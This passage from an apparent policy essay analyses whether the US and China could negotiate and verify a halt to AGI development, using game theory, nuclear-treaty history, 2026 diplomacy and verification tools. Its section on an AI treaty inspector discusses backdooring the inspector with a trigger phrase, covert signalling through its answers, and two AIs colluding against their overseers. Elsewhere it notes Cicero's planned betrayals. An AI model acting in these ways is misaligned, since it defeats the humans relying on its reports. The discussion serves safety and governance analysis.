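| Both race | 0.33 | −0.20 |
| It halts and the other races | −0.15 | −0.60 |

At 5% this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 0.33, although each would get 0.60 if both stopped.

At 20% the game is a stag hunt. The name comes from a story in Rousseau, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can run off and catch a hare alone. A hunter should stay if he expects the others to stay, because a share of the stag is better than a hare, and leave if he expects them to leave. Similarly, each state wants to halt if the other halts (0.60 against 0.20) and to race if the other races (−0.20 against −0.60).

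By raising both governments' estimates of p from 5% to 20%, persuasion can make each want to keep a halt it would otherwise want to break. But it does not give either of them a reason to stop first. If its rival is going to race anyway and p stays the same, a state faces the danger whatever it does, and racing at least gives it a chance at the prize. This is Bessent's argument that America can't pause because China won't. It holds even if p is 90%, so a more frightening demonstration doesn't refute it.

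Each government also needs assurance, meaning good grounds to expect that the other will halt. The more strongly it believes in the danger, the less assurance it needs. With the numbers above, a government that puts p at 11% should halt only if it is at least 92% sure that the other will. If it puts p at 20%, it needs to be 50% sure, and if it puts p at 50%, it needs to be only about 14% sure.

### What the game leaves out

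The result depends heavily on the assumption that a second racer adds no risk. If one project has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and a second would raise the total risk above about 31%, a state does better to halt even while its rival races. Two projects with independent 20% risks would bring the total to 36%, so a government that saw the risks that way should stop on its own.

If alignment is hard, it is hard for everybody, and two projects that use similar methods would tend to fail or succeed together. But officials tend to trust their own engineers more than a rival's. An American official who thinks a careful American project could finish first and restrain a careless Chinese one will conclude that racing makes the world safer, and a Chinese official can reason the same way about an American project.

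The two governments may also disagree about p. If Washington puts it at 20% and Beijing at 5%, Beijing would gain by breaking a halt. Washington can predict this and will race too, so convincing only one government achieves little.

The other numbers matter as much as p does. Someone who thinks a catastrophe would be 39 times as bad as winning would be good needs to see only a 1% risk to prefer a mutual halt. If the two countries shared the benefits of safer kinds of AI, raising H to 0.8, the threshold would fall from 10% to 5%. Diplomats can try to raise H without changing anyone's mind about the risk of extinction.

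A demonstration can also make officials less willing to halt. Suppose they watch an AI break into every major operating system and decide that winning the race is worth twice as much as they had thought, while a halt is worth the same as before. The level of danger at which they would halt rises from 10% to 28%. A demonstration that mostly shows the AI's power therefore has to raise their estimate of the danger a great deal just to keep them as willing to halt as before.

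### Hiroshima and the Baruch Plan

After August 1945 no government doubted what an atomic bomb could do, so the early history of nuclear weapons is a good test of whether knowing about a danger is enough to make states stop. Many of the people who had built the bomb wanted international control. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), which Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal prepared for the US government, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous step, beginning with the uranium mines.

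On June 14, 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented a stricter version to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, telling the delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead." Baruch added punishments for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape them. The United States would stop making bombs and give up those it had only once the control system was working.

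The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which all countries would ban the bomb, destroy existing stocks within three months, and discuss inspection afterward. The Americans would have had to disarm before any inspections began, whereas Baruch's plan would have required the Soviets to open their territory and give up their own project while the Americans still had their bombs. Truman wrote to Baruch that summer that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure nobody else could arm.

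The United States even demonstrated the bomb during the talks. On July 1, the Navy exploded one over a fleet of old warships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, with invited Soviet observers watching. The demonstration didn't bring the Soviet position any closer to the American one. At the end of December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

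Stalin understood the danger. Hiroshima was the clearest proof of the bomb's power that anyone could have given him, and it made him hurry. Two weeks later he put the Soviet bomb project under a powerful new committee. In the terms of the game, the bomb had a very low p. It threatened the country that lacked it far more than the country that built it, and it would not act against its owner, so knowing how destructive it was made it more attractive.

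This limits what can be inferred about AI from the Baruch Plan. The plan's failure is strong evidence against the idea that governments give up a technology once they see how destructive it is. But it doesn't show what two governments would do if each thought that building the technology would probably destroy its own country, because neither the US nor the Soviet government thought that in 1946.

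The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 came closer to that case, because the American and Soviet leaders both saw how easily the arms race could destroy their own countries. Their governments agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, and in August they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Even then, they limited only what each could check from a distance. They left out underground tests, largely because they could not agree on the inspections needed to detect them. The American stockpile kept growing for several more years.

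### Three meetings in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. In Beijing they adopted the phrase "constructive strategic stability" for the relationship they wanted. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, lists one outcome on AI from the first two meetings, an agreement to communicate better about risks. The other outcomes concerned trade, including a truce that runs until January 10, 2027.

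By September AI had moved to the top of the agenda. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) attributed this to concern about catastrophic risks to humanity. US and Chinese negotiators discussed AI the weekend before the summit, during trade consultations that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called candid and constructive.

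Xi said at the White House on September 24 that the two countries should each develop their strengths instead of guarding against each other, and that people must keep control of AI. Trump replied that AI bears on humanity's future and that the two countries should keep talking about it. Both statements come from the official Chinese account in Yicai's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026). In that account, neither leader proposes building less AI.

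The summit produced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue," since Trump prefers that term to "artificial intelligence," and said it was for exchanging views on "risks and benefits." *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the Chinese one says "AI." Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline. But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

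ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs and quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized" through working-level contacts and military crisis communications. That is a fair defense of modest steps. The channel could be quite valuable if an AI from one country attacked the other's computers without orders from its owners.

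### What the November round yielded

The dialogue's next round was due in November. On November 10, Bessent said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports a speech in which he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, but warned that "our interests will not always coincide." A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still listed the round as due and found no public statement about who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

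It isn't clear that a separate round took place. Trump and Xi met for an hour on November 19. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reproduces the official Chinese account, in which Xi called for more coordination against AI's security risks and Trump named "super intelligence" as an area for cooperation, along with farm products and energy. The account mentions no session of the dialogue and no result from one. By early December, neither government seemed to have announced a session.

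According to Bessent, the leaders did make one pledge at the meeting, agreeing that a human should be involved in any major military operation and that AI should not launch one by itself. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he called this one of the trip's main achievements. The pledge extends a narrower understanding from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting includes Xi's general remark about human control but doesn't mention the military pledge, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither side had explained how it would work.

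The pledge restricts how the two countries use AI but doesn't limit what they build. Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition," and in the same interview said that American labs had to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models.

### Paris and the United Nations

On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signers promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

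On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). This is more ambitious than the Paris Call, but it is a request, and the United Nations would have trouble enforcing any resulting framework because the United States and China can each veto Security Council action, a power Baruch tried to remove in 1946.

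| Step in 2026 | What it asks or requires | Does it limit AI development? |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue (September) | Exchanging views on risks and benefits | No, it promises talk |
| US–China incident channel (September) | Warning each other of serious incidents | No, it promises talk |
| Paris Call (November 9) | Some outside testing and shared alerts | No |
| US chip rule (November 16) | Licenses for advanced American chips in five countries | Yes, but it is aimed at China and other US adversaries |
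| Military pledge (November 19) | Human involvement in major military operations | No, it limits use |
| UN appeal (November 23) | Agreeing on a framework within a year | No, it asks for talks |

The chip rule, which the United States imposed three days before the Shenzhen meeting, is the only item in the table that holds back anyone's AI development. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) explains that the rule covers data centers in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where Chinese companies could otherwise rent computing power that they cannot buy. Slowing a rival is a way to win a race, and it also makes assurance harder to get, since Beijing can reasonably ask why the United States restricts only other countries' AI development if it fears AI for everyone's sake.

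### Whether interests set a ceiling on persuasion

A skeptic about persuasion would say that the leaders have already gone about as far as their interests allow, and that they will agree to anything that makes an accident less likely without setting them back in the race. On the day he met Xi, Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" of AI and would not allow it. He called AI "almost completely good," with some bad elements to manage. On this view, a better argument or a more frightening demonstration would lead to more hotlines and more pledges about human control, but not a halt.

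The more hopeful reading is that a country's interests are partly what its leaders believe them to be, and that those beliefs changed quickly in 2026. Early in the year the American government treated talk of AI safety as an obstacle, and in the spring Chinese officials first dismissed Mythos and then began to worry. By September both governments had agreed that AI incidents could be serious enough to need a direct line between them. In the game, p is a belief, so changing it also changes what is in a state's interest.

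The game also suggests why it is hard to tell which reading is right. A government that raised its estimate of p from 1% to 8% would have changed its mind a great deal, but it would still race if its threshold were 10%. It might well set up a hotline while it raced. If its estimate then rose by another few points, it could suddenly become willing to join a halt. We would therefore expect the steps taken in 2026 both from leaders who will never go further and from leaders who are close to joining a halt.

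Asking the country leading in AI to give up some of its advantage would help to show whether it cares only about winning. The United States and China could, for example, notify each other of their largest training runs or agree to cap their size, even at a very high level. Notification would give a rival useful information and a cap would close off an option, so a government that cared only about winning would probably refuse both.

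Neither has done so, and for now the skeptical reading fits the record better. But it would also have fitted the record in June 1963, when Washington and Moscow had agreed only to a hotline. They signed a partial test ban within two months, though it took the Cuban missile crisis, which nearly killed a great many people, to get them there.

### Politics at home

Even a leader who wanted a halt would need the country's support. In the United States, the main obstacle is the fear of losing the lead, which seems to persist however large the lead is. Bessent said China was probably "many years behind" in making its own AI chips, yet insisted that American labs could not slow down. An alleged spying scandal at Nvidia, which Beijing calls a smear, has also strengthened the members of Congress who want stricter export controls. Amid this distrust, a president who proposed a joint halt to Xi would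 have to explain why China could be trusted to keep it.

A formal treaty would need the votes of two thirds of the senators present. A president can make a less formal agreement alone, but it would be as easy to cancel as Biden's order on AI was.

In China, the Communist Party controls the press and does not tolerate independent political campaigns, so nobody could run a public movement for a halt like the ones in the West. Much of the evidence on persuading voters is therefore irrelevant there. Scientists can still reach the people who decide. Andrew Yao, one of the country's most respected computer scientists, has signed international warnings about extreme risks from AI, and in July 2024 the Party's leadership called for a system of oversight to keep AI safe. If the leaders were convinced, they could stop Chinese developers without winning an election or a vote in an independent legislature.

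The lack of open debate in China does more damage to assurance. American and Chinese officials can both judge how seriously the United States takes the danger from its newspapers and votes, but nobody outside the Chinese leadership can easily tell whether it fears AGI or is only saying so while its laboratories catch up. In a stag hunt, each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so a sincere change of mind in Beijing might have little effect in Washington, because Washington could not see it. Inspections could partly make up for this, if the two sides could agree on how to carry them out.

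The relationship between the United States and China currently depends heavily on Trump and Xi. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen, "As long as you and I are in charge ..." Trump's term ends in January 2029, and a halt would have to last much longer than that.

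## Whether AI can help to negotiate and verify a ban

Inspections could keep a halt going after Trump and Xi leave office, if the United States and China could agree on terms and verify compliance. AI mediators have done fairly well in experiments with ordinary people, but nobody has shown that they can get hostile governments to agree. Most of the work of verifying a ban is finding and watching computer chips, which would take less AI than supporters of a treaty AI might expect. Inspectors would need a capable AI mainly to judge secret code and research, which is where the two sides would have the most trouble trusting it.

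### Experiments with AI mediators

The best-known AI mediator is the "Habermas Machine," named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler and colleagues (2024) trained this language model to write statements that everyone in a small group could endorse. The model first learned from people's ratings which statements a group was likely to approve. Group members then wrote down their own opinions on a divisive question, such as Brexit or the minimum wage. The model drafted a group statement, the members criticized it, and the model revised it.

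Tessler and colleagues ran their experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. Participants preferred the AI's statements to human mediators' statements, and rated the AI's as clearer, more informative and less biased. The groups were also less divided afterward, which didn't happen when people only shared their opinions with one another.

These groups had a much easier task than two hostile governments would. Their members had no power to adopt the policies they discussed, so they lost nothing by endorsing a statement, whereas a government that signs a ban gives up a technology. They also had little reason to misstate their opinions, while diplomats routinely hide how far their governments would go. Finally, the AI was trying to win approval, which is easier with vague wording because each side can read it in its own way. In a treaty, vague wording would lead to a dispute as soon as it was unclear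 whether a training run broke the ban.

In a more recent experiment, reported in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) had 164 people play a seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey with a buyer who wanted the opposite outcome. The buyer had ordered the jersey for a sick nephew, and each side had already posted a bad review of the other. They argued by text message about a refund, the reviews and apologies, and sellers could earn a bonus for getting what they cared about most. Some had an AI mediator, some had an untrained human one, and some had none.

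The sellers' negative emotion fell from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1 after the AI spoke, while the human mediators had no clear effect. The AI also suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the human mediators. When the two sides cared about different things, the AI seemed to help them find better deals, though this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

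The most important result for a ban is how often the talks failed. Somebody walked away in 47% of the disputes with an AI mediator, 54% of those with no mediator and 58% of those with a human one. Those differences could easily be due to chance. So Hale and Gratch have some evidence that AI improves tempers and deals, but none that it produces agreements people would not otherwise have reached. The buyer in their experiment was also an AI, and trained human mediators might have done better than the untrained ones.

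Unlike any diplomat, the mediators could see both sides' real priorities. The buyer put 57 of its 100 points on getting a refund and only 14 on keeping its bad review up, so a seller who mainly wanted the review removed could offer a refund in exchange. The sellers had a reason to state their priorities honestly, since their bonus depended on those priorities. A government, by contrast, can't ask much in return for a concession it admits it cares little about, and it would worry that whatever it told the mediator might reach the mediator's developers.

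An AI might work out each side's priorities anyway. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) tested an AI that prepares people for talks. The AI raised their trust and confidence about as much as human mediators did, and its errors in guessing what they wanted were 36% smaller. This skill would be valuable in a neutral mediator, but it would alarm a government that suspected the mediator of working for the other side.

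AI can also bargain for one side. Some of the best evidence comes from Diplomacy, a board game in which players form and break alliances. In 2022 Meta's Cicero played 40 games of it online and ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game. Meta had tried to make Cicero honest, but other researchers later found games in which it had promised support to a player it was planning to betray. If two delegations used advisers like this, each might bargain more skillfully but trust the other even less.

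*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way around the secrecy problem, in which two parties who don't trust each other give their secrets to a capable AI that keeps no memory and can release only what both have agreed to. Washington and Beijing could each tell it the worst terms they would accept, and it would report only whether any deal satisfied both. If the answer was yes, the diplomats would know that the talks were worth continuing. But each government would still be tempted to exaggerate its demands, and if both did, the AI might report that no deal was possible when one was.

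So far, AI mediators look like useful assistants for governments that already want a deal, but the evidence for even that is thin. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* notes that relatively few studies have measured how well AI mediates. The studies above involved British citizens and Americans arguing about a jersey, rather than governments.

### What a ban has to check

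An agreement does little good if neither side can tell whether the other is keeping it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two parts. First, each country declares what its large clusters of chips are doing, and the others check that this work happened and followed the rules. Second, they check that nobody is doing undeclared work in known or hidden data centers.

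The draft treaty by MIRI's researchers, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, gives a concrete idea of the rules that inspectors would be checking. Its main limits are:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring. Developers may add no more than 10^23 operations of further training to a model that already exists.
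- Within 120 days, every country moves each cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a declared facility that inspectors can visit. It then updates its list of clusters at least every 90 days.
- Nobody may do research that would greatly improve general-purpose AI, make AI chips more efficient, or let people train large models outside the declared facilities.
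- A country that wants to leave gives 12 months' notice, and during that time it hands over or disables its clusters.

The United States and China would run the agreement together at first, each with a veto. MIRI's researchers doubt that governments will sign it soon, so they also describe smaller early steps, including hotlines and advance notice of large training runs. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September is roughly such a hotline.

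The limits on training would not work for long without the limits on research. By the draft's estimates, 16 H100s would need two years to reach the forbidden 10^24 operations. But better algorithms have been cutting the computing needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. If that continued for four years, the same 16 chips, which nobody would be monitoring, could train an equally capable model in about nine days. The research limits are also the hardest part of the ban to check. According to the draft, it would help that probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do this research, since inspectors could interview many of them.

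The draft is also out of date in one important way. It restricts how people train AI much more than how they use it, because in August 2025 running existing models seemed unlikely to advance AI research much. The drafters warned that an AI able to automate much of AI development would require controls on use as well, and that these would be more invasive. Since AI already seems to be speeding up Anthropic's research, a treaty signed now would probably have to require checks on what the AIs in a data center were working on. These checks would expose far more private information than counting the operations the AIs performed, which is the best argument for an AI inspector.

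### Which methods exist

Experts seem to disagree about whether anyone could verify a ban today. MIRI's researchers think their agreement would have been technically sufficient in 2025. But *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) says that rules on data center computing can't be verified yet, though they probably could be after five years of serious effort.

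Harack and colleagues and MIRI's draft disagree less than it appears. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and spy agencies will keep using AI and will insist on keeping that work secret. MIRI's draft would require countries to switch off any chips that inspectors can't check. Inspectors can confirm fairly easily that a chip is off, using seals, cameras and an electricity meter. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue more generally, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, that inspectors with more physical access can often do without technology that isn't ready. So governments frightened enough to accept intrusive inspections and leave many chips idle could start now, while those that wanted to keep using AI in private would have to wait for better tools.

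| Method | What it can check | How ready it is | Does it need advanced AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and spying | Large hidden data centers | In use now | No, though AI could sort the evidence |
| On-site inspectors, seals and cameras | Whether chips are where a country says, and switched off | Usable now, with many staff | No |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects and forbidden research | Usable with little preparation | No |
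| Recorders on network cables, power sensors | What declared chips are doing | Months to build, longer to prove and install | No |
| A data center that both sides trust | Secret records | A few years | No |
| Stronger security features inside chips | What each chip is doing | Two to five years to develop, then more to install | No |
| An AI that reads code and research | Whether secret work breaks the rules | Unproven | Yes |

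On-site inspectors are the most commonly proposed way to verify AI agreements. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight sets of proposals and finds inspectors in seven of them, but new mechanisms inside chips in only four. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, though it takes a lot of labor and can't monitor a site continuously. Cameras and seals can fill some of the gaps. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals around the world.

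Nuclear inspections also show that simple methods can achieve a lot. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) reports that the IAEA, with tips from governments, caught North Korea submitting false reports and probably hiding facilities. It concludes that inspectors of AI chips would mostly face problems that nuclear inspectors have already solved, if governments prepare in time. But detection did not stop North Korea, which later left the nuclear treaty and built a bomb.

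Smaller hidden data centers are harder to find. MIRI's researchers think intelligence agencies can easily find one with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They aren't sure about 1,000, and below 100 they expect it to be quite difficult. AI could help by analyzing customs forms, sales records, satellite images and electricity data to identify places for agents to look. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes ten methods and separates those a country can use alone from those that need the suspected country's permission. Each country could use its own AI on evidence it gathered alone, so nobody else would have to trust that AI.

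### An inspection that keeps the secrets

The hard case is a data center that both sides know about but that is full of secrets. Suppose an American data center declares that in October it only ran existing models for customers, and China wants to know whether it also trained a forbidden one. Harack and colleagues describe an inspection that would answer this without showing China the data. With an AI added to read the code, it could go like this:

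1. Before October, engineers from both countries examine the data center and attach recorders to its network cables.
2. As the machines work, the recorders convert everything that passes through the cables into short strings of characters, called cryptographic commitments, and send them to China. The strings reveal nothing about the data, but if anyone changed the data later, the strings would no longer match it.
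3. In November, the Americans bring an encrypted copy of the October records, including the programs and models, to a neutral data center that both countries built and guard.
4. A simple program there recalculates the strings and compares them with China's copies. If they match, the records are genuine.
5. Another simple program repeats a random sample of the declared work to see whether the results come out the same. It also adds up all the operations, to see whether they account for everything the machines could have done in the month.
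6. An AI reads the programs and judges whether any of them trained a new model or carried out forbidden research.
7. The neutral data center releases one of three answers, "kept," "broken" or "unclear," and erases everything else.

China's tests can stay secret too. If the Americans knew exactly what the AI would look for, they could write programs that passed the test and still broke the rule.

Parts of this already work. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a demonstration in which OpenMined, a nonprofit, worked with Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic. Each side could inspect the code before it ran on private data from several organizations, and the run did not reveal any organization's data to the others. The demonstration relied on confidential computing, a security feature of some recent AI chips that keeps data hidden even while the chip is processing it. Companies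 designed this feature to protect commercial secrets. Harack thinks it is probably good enough for that, but would not rely on it if the United States or China tried hard to break it.

Harack and colleagues suggest running confidential computing and the network recorders side by side, so that a cheater would have to defeat both. The recorders are easier to trust because the two countries could make them together from older, simpler chips, whereas an advanced AI chip is so complex that nobody can check its whole structure without destroying it. But nobody has yet installed such recorders across a large data center, and Harack and colleagues concede that many questions about cost and difficulty remain open.

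### Trusting the AI inspector

Only the sixth step of that inspection needs a capable AI. It is also the step a cheater would most want to control, because an AI that one side had tampered with could spy or lie.

Spying is easier to prevent. An answer chosen from three possibilities carries at most about 1.6 bits of information. Even if the AI used its answers as a secret code, it would need 10,000 inspections to send two kilobytes, which is about a page of text. It could not smuggle out a model as long as only its answers leave the building.

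A lie is much harder to detect. Suppose American engineers trained the AI to answer "kept" whenever a certain odd phrase appears in a program. Chinese engineers could test it on thousands of programs without ever using the phrase. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) proposes to run an AI inside secure hardware that gives several parties tamper-resistant evidence of what it computed. This would prove that the agreed AI, rather than a substitute, had read the records, but not that it was honest.

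The two countries could build the inspector together, training it from the beginning on data that both had examined. Some joint work on verification has begun. In November 2026, Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how the two countries might check each other's safety commitments. They discuss research on verification tools that both sides could trust, but caution that the available methods vary in maturity and need more testing. A jointly built AI raises further problems. Each side would have to show the other some of what it knows about training AI. Either could hide a trigger phrase among billions of pages of training text, where the other would struggle to find it. Even if neither cheated, the AI might have aims of its own, and nobody can yet read a model's aims from the numbers that make it up.

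Alternatively, each country could bring its own AI, and the neutral data center would report "kept" only if both AIs agreed. A lying American AI could no longer clear an American data center by itself. Suppose each AI misses 10% of violations and raises a false alarm at 5% of innocent sites, and that their mistakes are independent. Together they would miss only 1% of violations but raise false alarms at almost 10% of innocent sites, or about 49 in a round of 500. Somebody would have to resolve each alarm. A government could also have its AI raise false alarms on purpose, hoping that human inspectors would go in and see its rival's secrets.

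The mistakes might not be independent either. Developers in both countries use similar methods and train their models on much of the same text, so the same trick could fool both AIs. Two capable AIs might also cooperate against the people they work for, as they do in the fictional treaties of *AI 2027*.

The third possibility is to replace the capable AI with tools too simple to have aims. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a device that records all the traffic entering and leaving a cluster, and is meant to work even if the two sides have no processor that both trust. Electricity meters are even simpler. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the current that an Nvidia H200 chip drew while it trained AI, ran AI and did other work. In some tests, the chip was secretly training AI while it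 was supposedly serving customers. This is the right kind of cheating to study, but results from one chip in a laboratory may not hold for a data center, whose owner can add other work to disguise the pattern.

Engineers from both countries can take a simple tool apart and agree on what it does, which they can't do with a capable AI. However, a simple tool can verify only simple facts. A meter may show that a data center was training something, but not whether an AI that was supposedly helping customers was actually inventing a better training method.

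Negotiators could reduce their dependence on the AI by using it only to report violations. If it had to identify the exact lines of a program that broke the rules, a simple tool or a few human inspectors could check those lines without having to trust the AI. This would also discourage false alarms, since an accusation without evidence would fail. But if the AI reported no violation, inspectors would have nothing to check, and they couldn't tell whether the data center had kept the rules, the violation was too sophisticated for the AI to detect, or someone had trained the AI to ignore violations.

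A treaty would still depend on people to report forbidden research. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programs could start with little preparation, but they can't say how well the programs would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If AI did most of the work, a secret project that once needed hundreds of researchers might need only a few dozen, which would leave fewer people to report it.

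## Whether any of this would be fast enough

Inspection tools that take five years to build would be no use if another developer could build an unsafe AGI in one. Before inspections can begin, people also have to produce convincing evidence, persuade governments with it, agree on terms and put the agreement into force. All of this has to happen before another developer can build an unsafe AGI.

### The time available

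In Yudkowsky's best case, there would be three months to two years before too many others have AGI. This assumes that the first few developers each decide not to scale their own AGI up to the dangerous level, and that people have already resolved a lot of other social difficulties.

The window would also close almost immediately if somebody stole the AI in the first month. Christiano told Patel that security at the leading labs is not strong enough. He thinks that if a lab built a very powerful AI and held it back for safety reasons, there is a good chance that the system, or the techniques for building it, would leak or be stolen. The leader may also need some of its lead to check its own AI. If it is ten months ahead and spends four months on alignment, six months remain for diplomacy.

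On the other hand, the agreement only has to bind the countries that could build AGI soon at first. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated the 1963 test ban by themselves, and most other countries joined afterward.

### How quickly governments moved in 2026

The months after Anthropic disclosed Mythos on April 7 give some idea of how fast governments react to a demonstration.

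| Event in 2026 | Days after the disclosure |
|---|---|
| Trump and Xi meet in Beijing and agree to hold talks on AI (May 14) | 37 |
| Trump signs the order on testing (June 2) | 56 |
| Washington bars foreigners from two Anthropic models (June 12) | 66 |
| Deadline for agencies to design the testing scheme (August 1) | 116 |
| The United States and China agree on a dialogue and an incident channel (September 25) | 171 |
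| Trump and Xi agree to keep humans involved in military decisions (November 19) | 226 |

Eight weeks from disclosure to order would fit inside even a three-month window. Some of that time went on politics, since Trump called off the first ceremony and signed less than two weeks later, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). The order itself, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies another 60 days to design the scheme.

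Agreement between the two countries took much longer. China's foreign ministry confirmed on May 19 that the leaders had agreed to an "intergovernmental dialogue" (Brookings, 2026). In July, Quartz (2026) reported that nobody had settled the attendees, location or agenda, and that China would spend the next month deciding which ministries would send officials. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced the agreement on the dialogue and the channel in late September, more than four months after the Beijing summit.

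Part of this slowness dates back to the first official US–China talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, which achieved little because the two sides had expected different conversations. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift export controls. By July 2026 China was asking for technical talks instead of political ones, so the two governments took about two years to want roughly the same kind of talks.

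Governments would probably be slower with a ban than they were with the steps in the table, which were all far easier to accept. Mythos also wasn't the only cause of those steps. But neither government was treating the matter as an emergency, and the export controls of June 12 took effect in an evening.

### How long two treaties took

In May 1985, three British scientists reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. Twenty-eight months later, in September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limits the chemicals responsible. It took effect 15 months after that, in January 1989. Firm evidence that these chemicals were causing the thinning did not come out until weeks after the signing, so governments can act before the science is settled.

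They had unusual advantages, though. A few companies made most of the chemicals and could develop substitutes. Two chemists had published the underlying theory in 1974, and governments had signed a general ozone treaty that set no limits two months before the British scientists published. The protocol still came into force more than 14 years after the theory was published, and its first limits were mild, a freeze and then a cut of half by the end of the 1990s.

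Talks on the partial nuclear test ban opened in Geneva on October 31, 1958, and the three negotiating governments signed the treaty almost five years later, on August 5, 1963. But the final round of talks, in Moscow, took only 11 days. The US Senate approved the treaty seven weeks after the signing, and it was in force by October 10.

The final round of the nuclear test ban talks went quickly because the negotiators left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. They had argued for years about how many inspections to allow, and by early 1963 the Americans wanted seven a year and the Soviets offered three. A ban on AGI could not avoid inspections this way, because nobody can tell from a distance what a data center is computing.

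The Geneva talks did bring a quick pause in nuclear testing. Both sides stopped within days of the opening, without a treaty or inspections, and the pause lasted almost three years. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and within two months had exploded the largest bomb ever built. The United States and China could also halt their largest training runs while diplomats worked on a treaty. That may be the only way to reach a treaty if time is short, but either country could use the pause to prepare for a race.

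### A timetable for a ban

The next table adds up the time each step would take if the leading developer got its alarming result today. Most of the figures come from cases in which governments were especially fast or slow. The first row has no good precedent, so its figures are guesses.

| Step | Best case, in months | Worst case, in months |
|---|---|---|
| Producing evidence that a rival can repeat | 1 | 6 |
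| Convincing both governments | 2 (the June order) | 26 (waiting for the next US president) |
| Agreeing on terms | 0.5 (the Moscow round) | 57 (all the test ban talks) |
| Ratifying | 2 (the test ban) | 16 (the ozone treaty) |
| Setting up inspections | 4 (the deadline in MIRI's draft) | 60 (developing new tools first) |
| Total | 9.5 | 165 |

The best case takes well under two years, but that is still three times as long as Yudkowsky's shortest window. The best case would shrink to 7.5 months if inspectors started work while legislatures were still ratifying the treaty. The worst case takes almost 14 years, or almost nine if engineers developed the tools during the talks.

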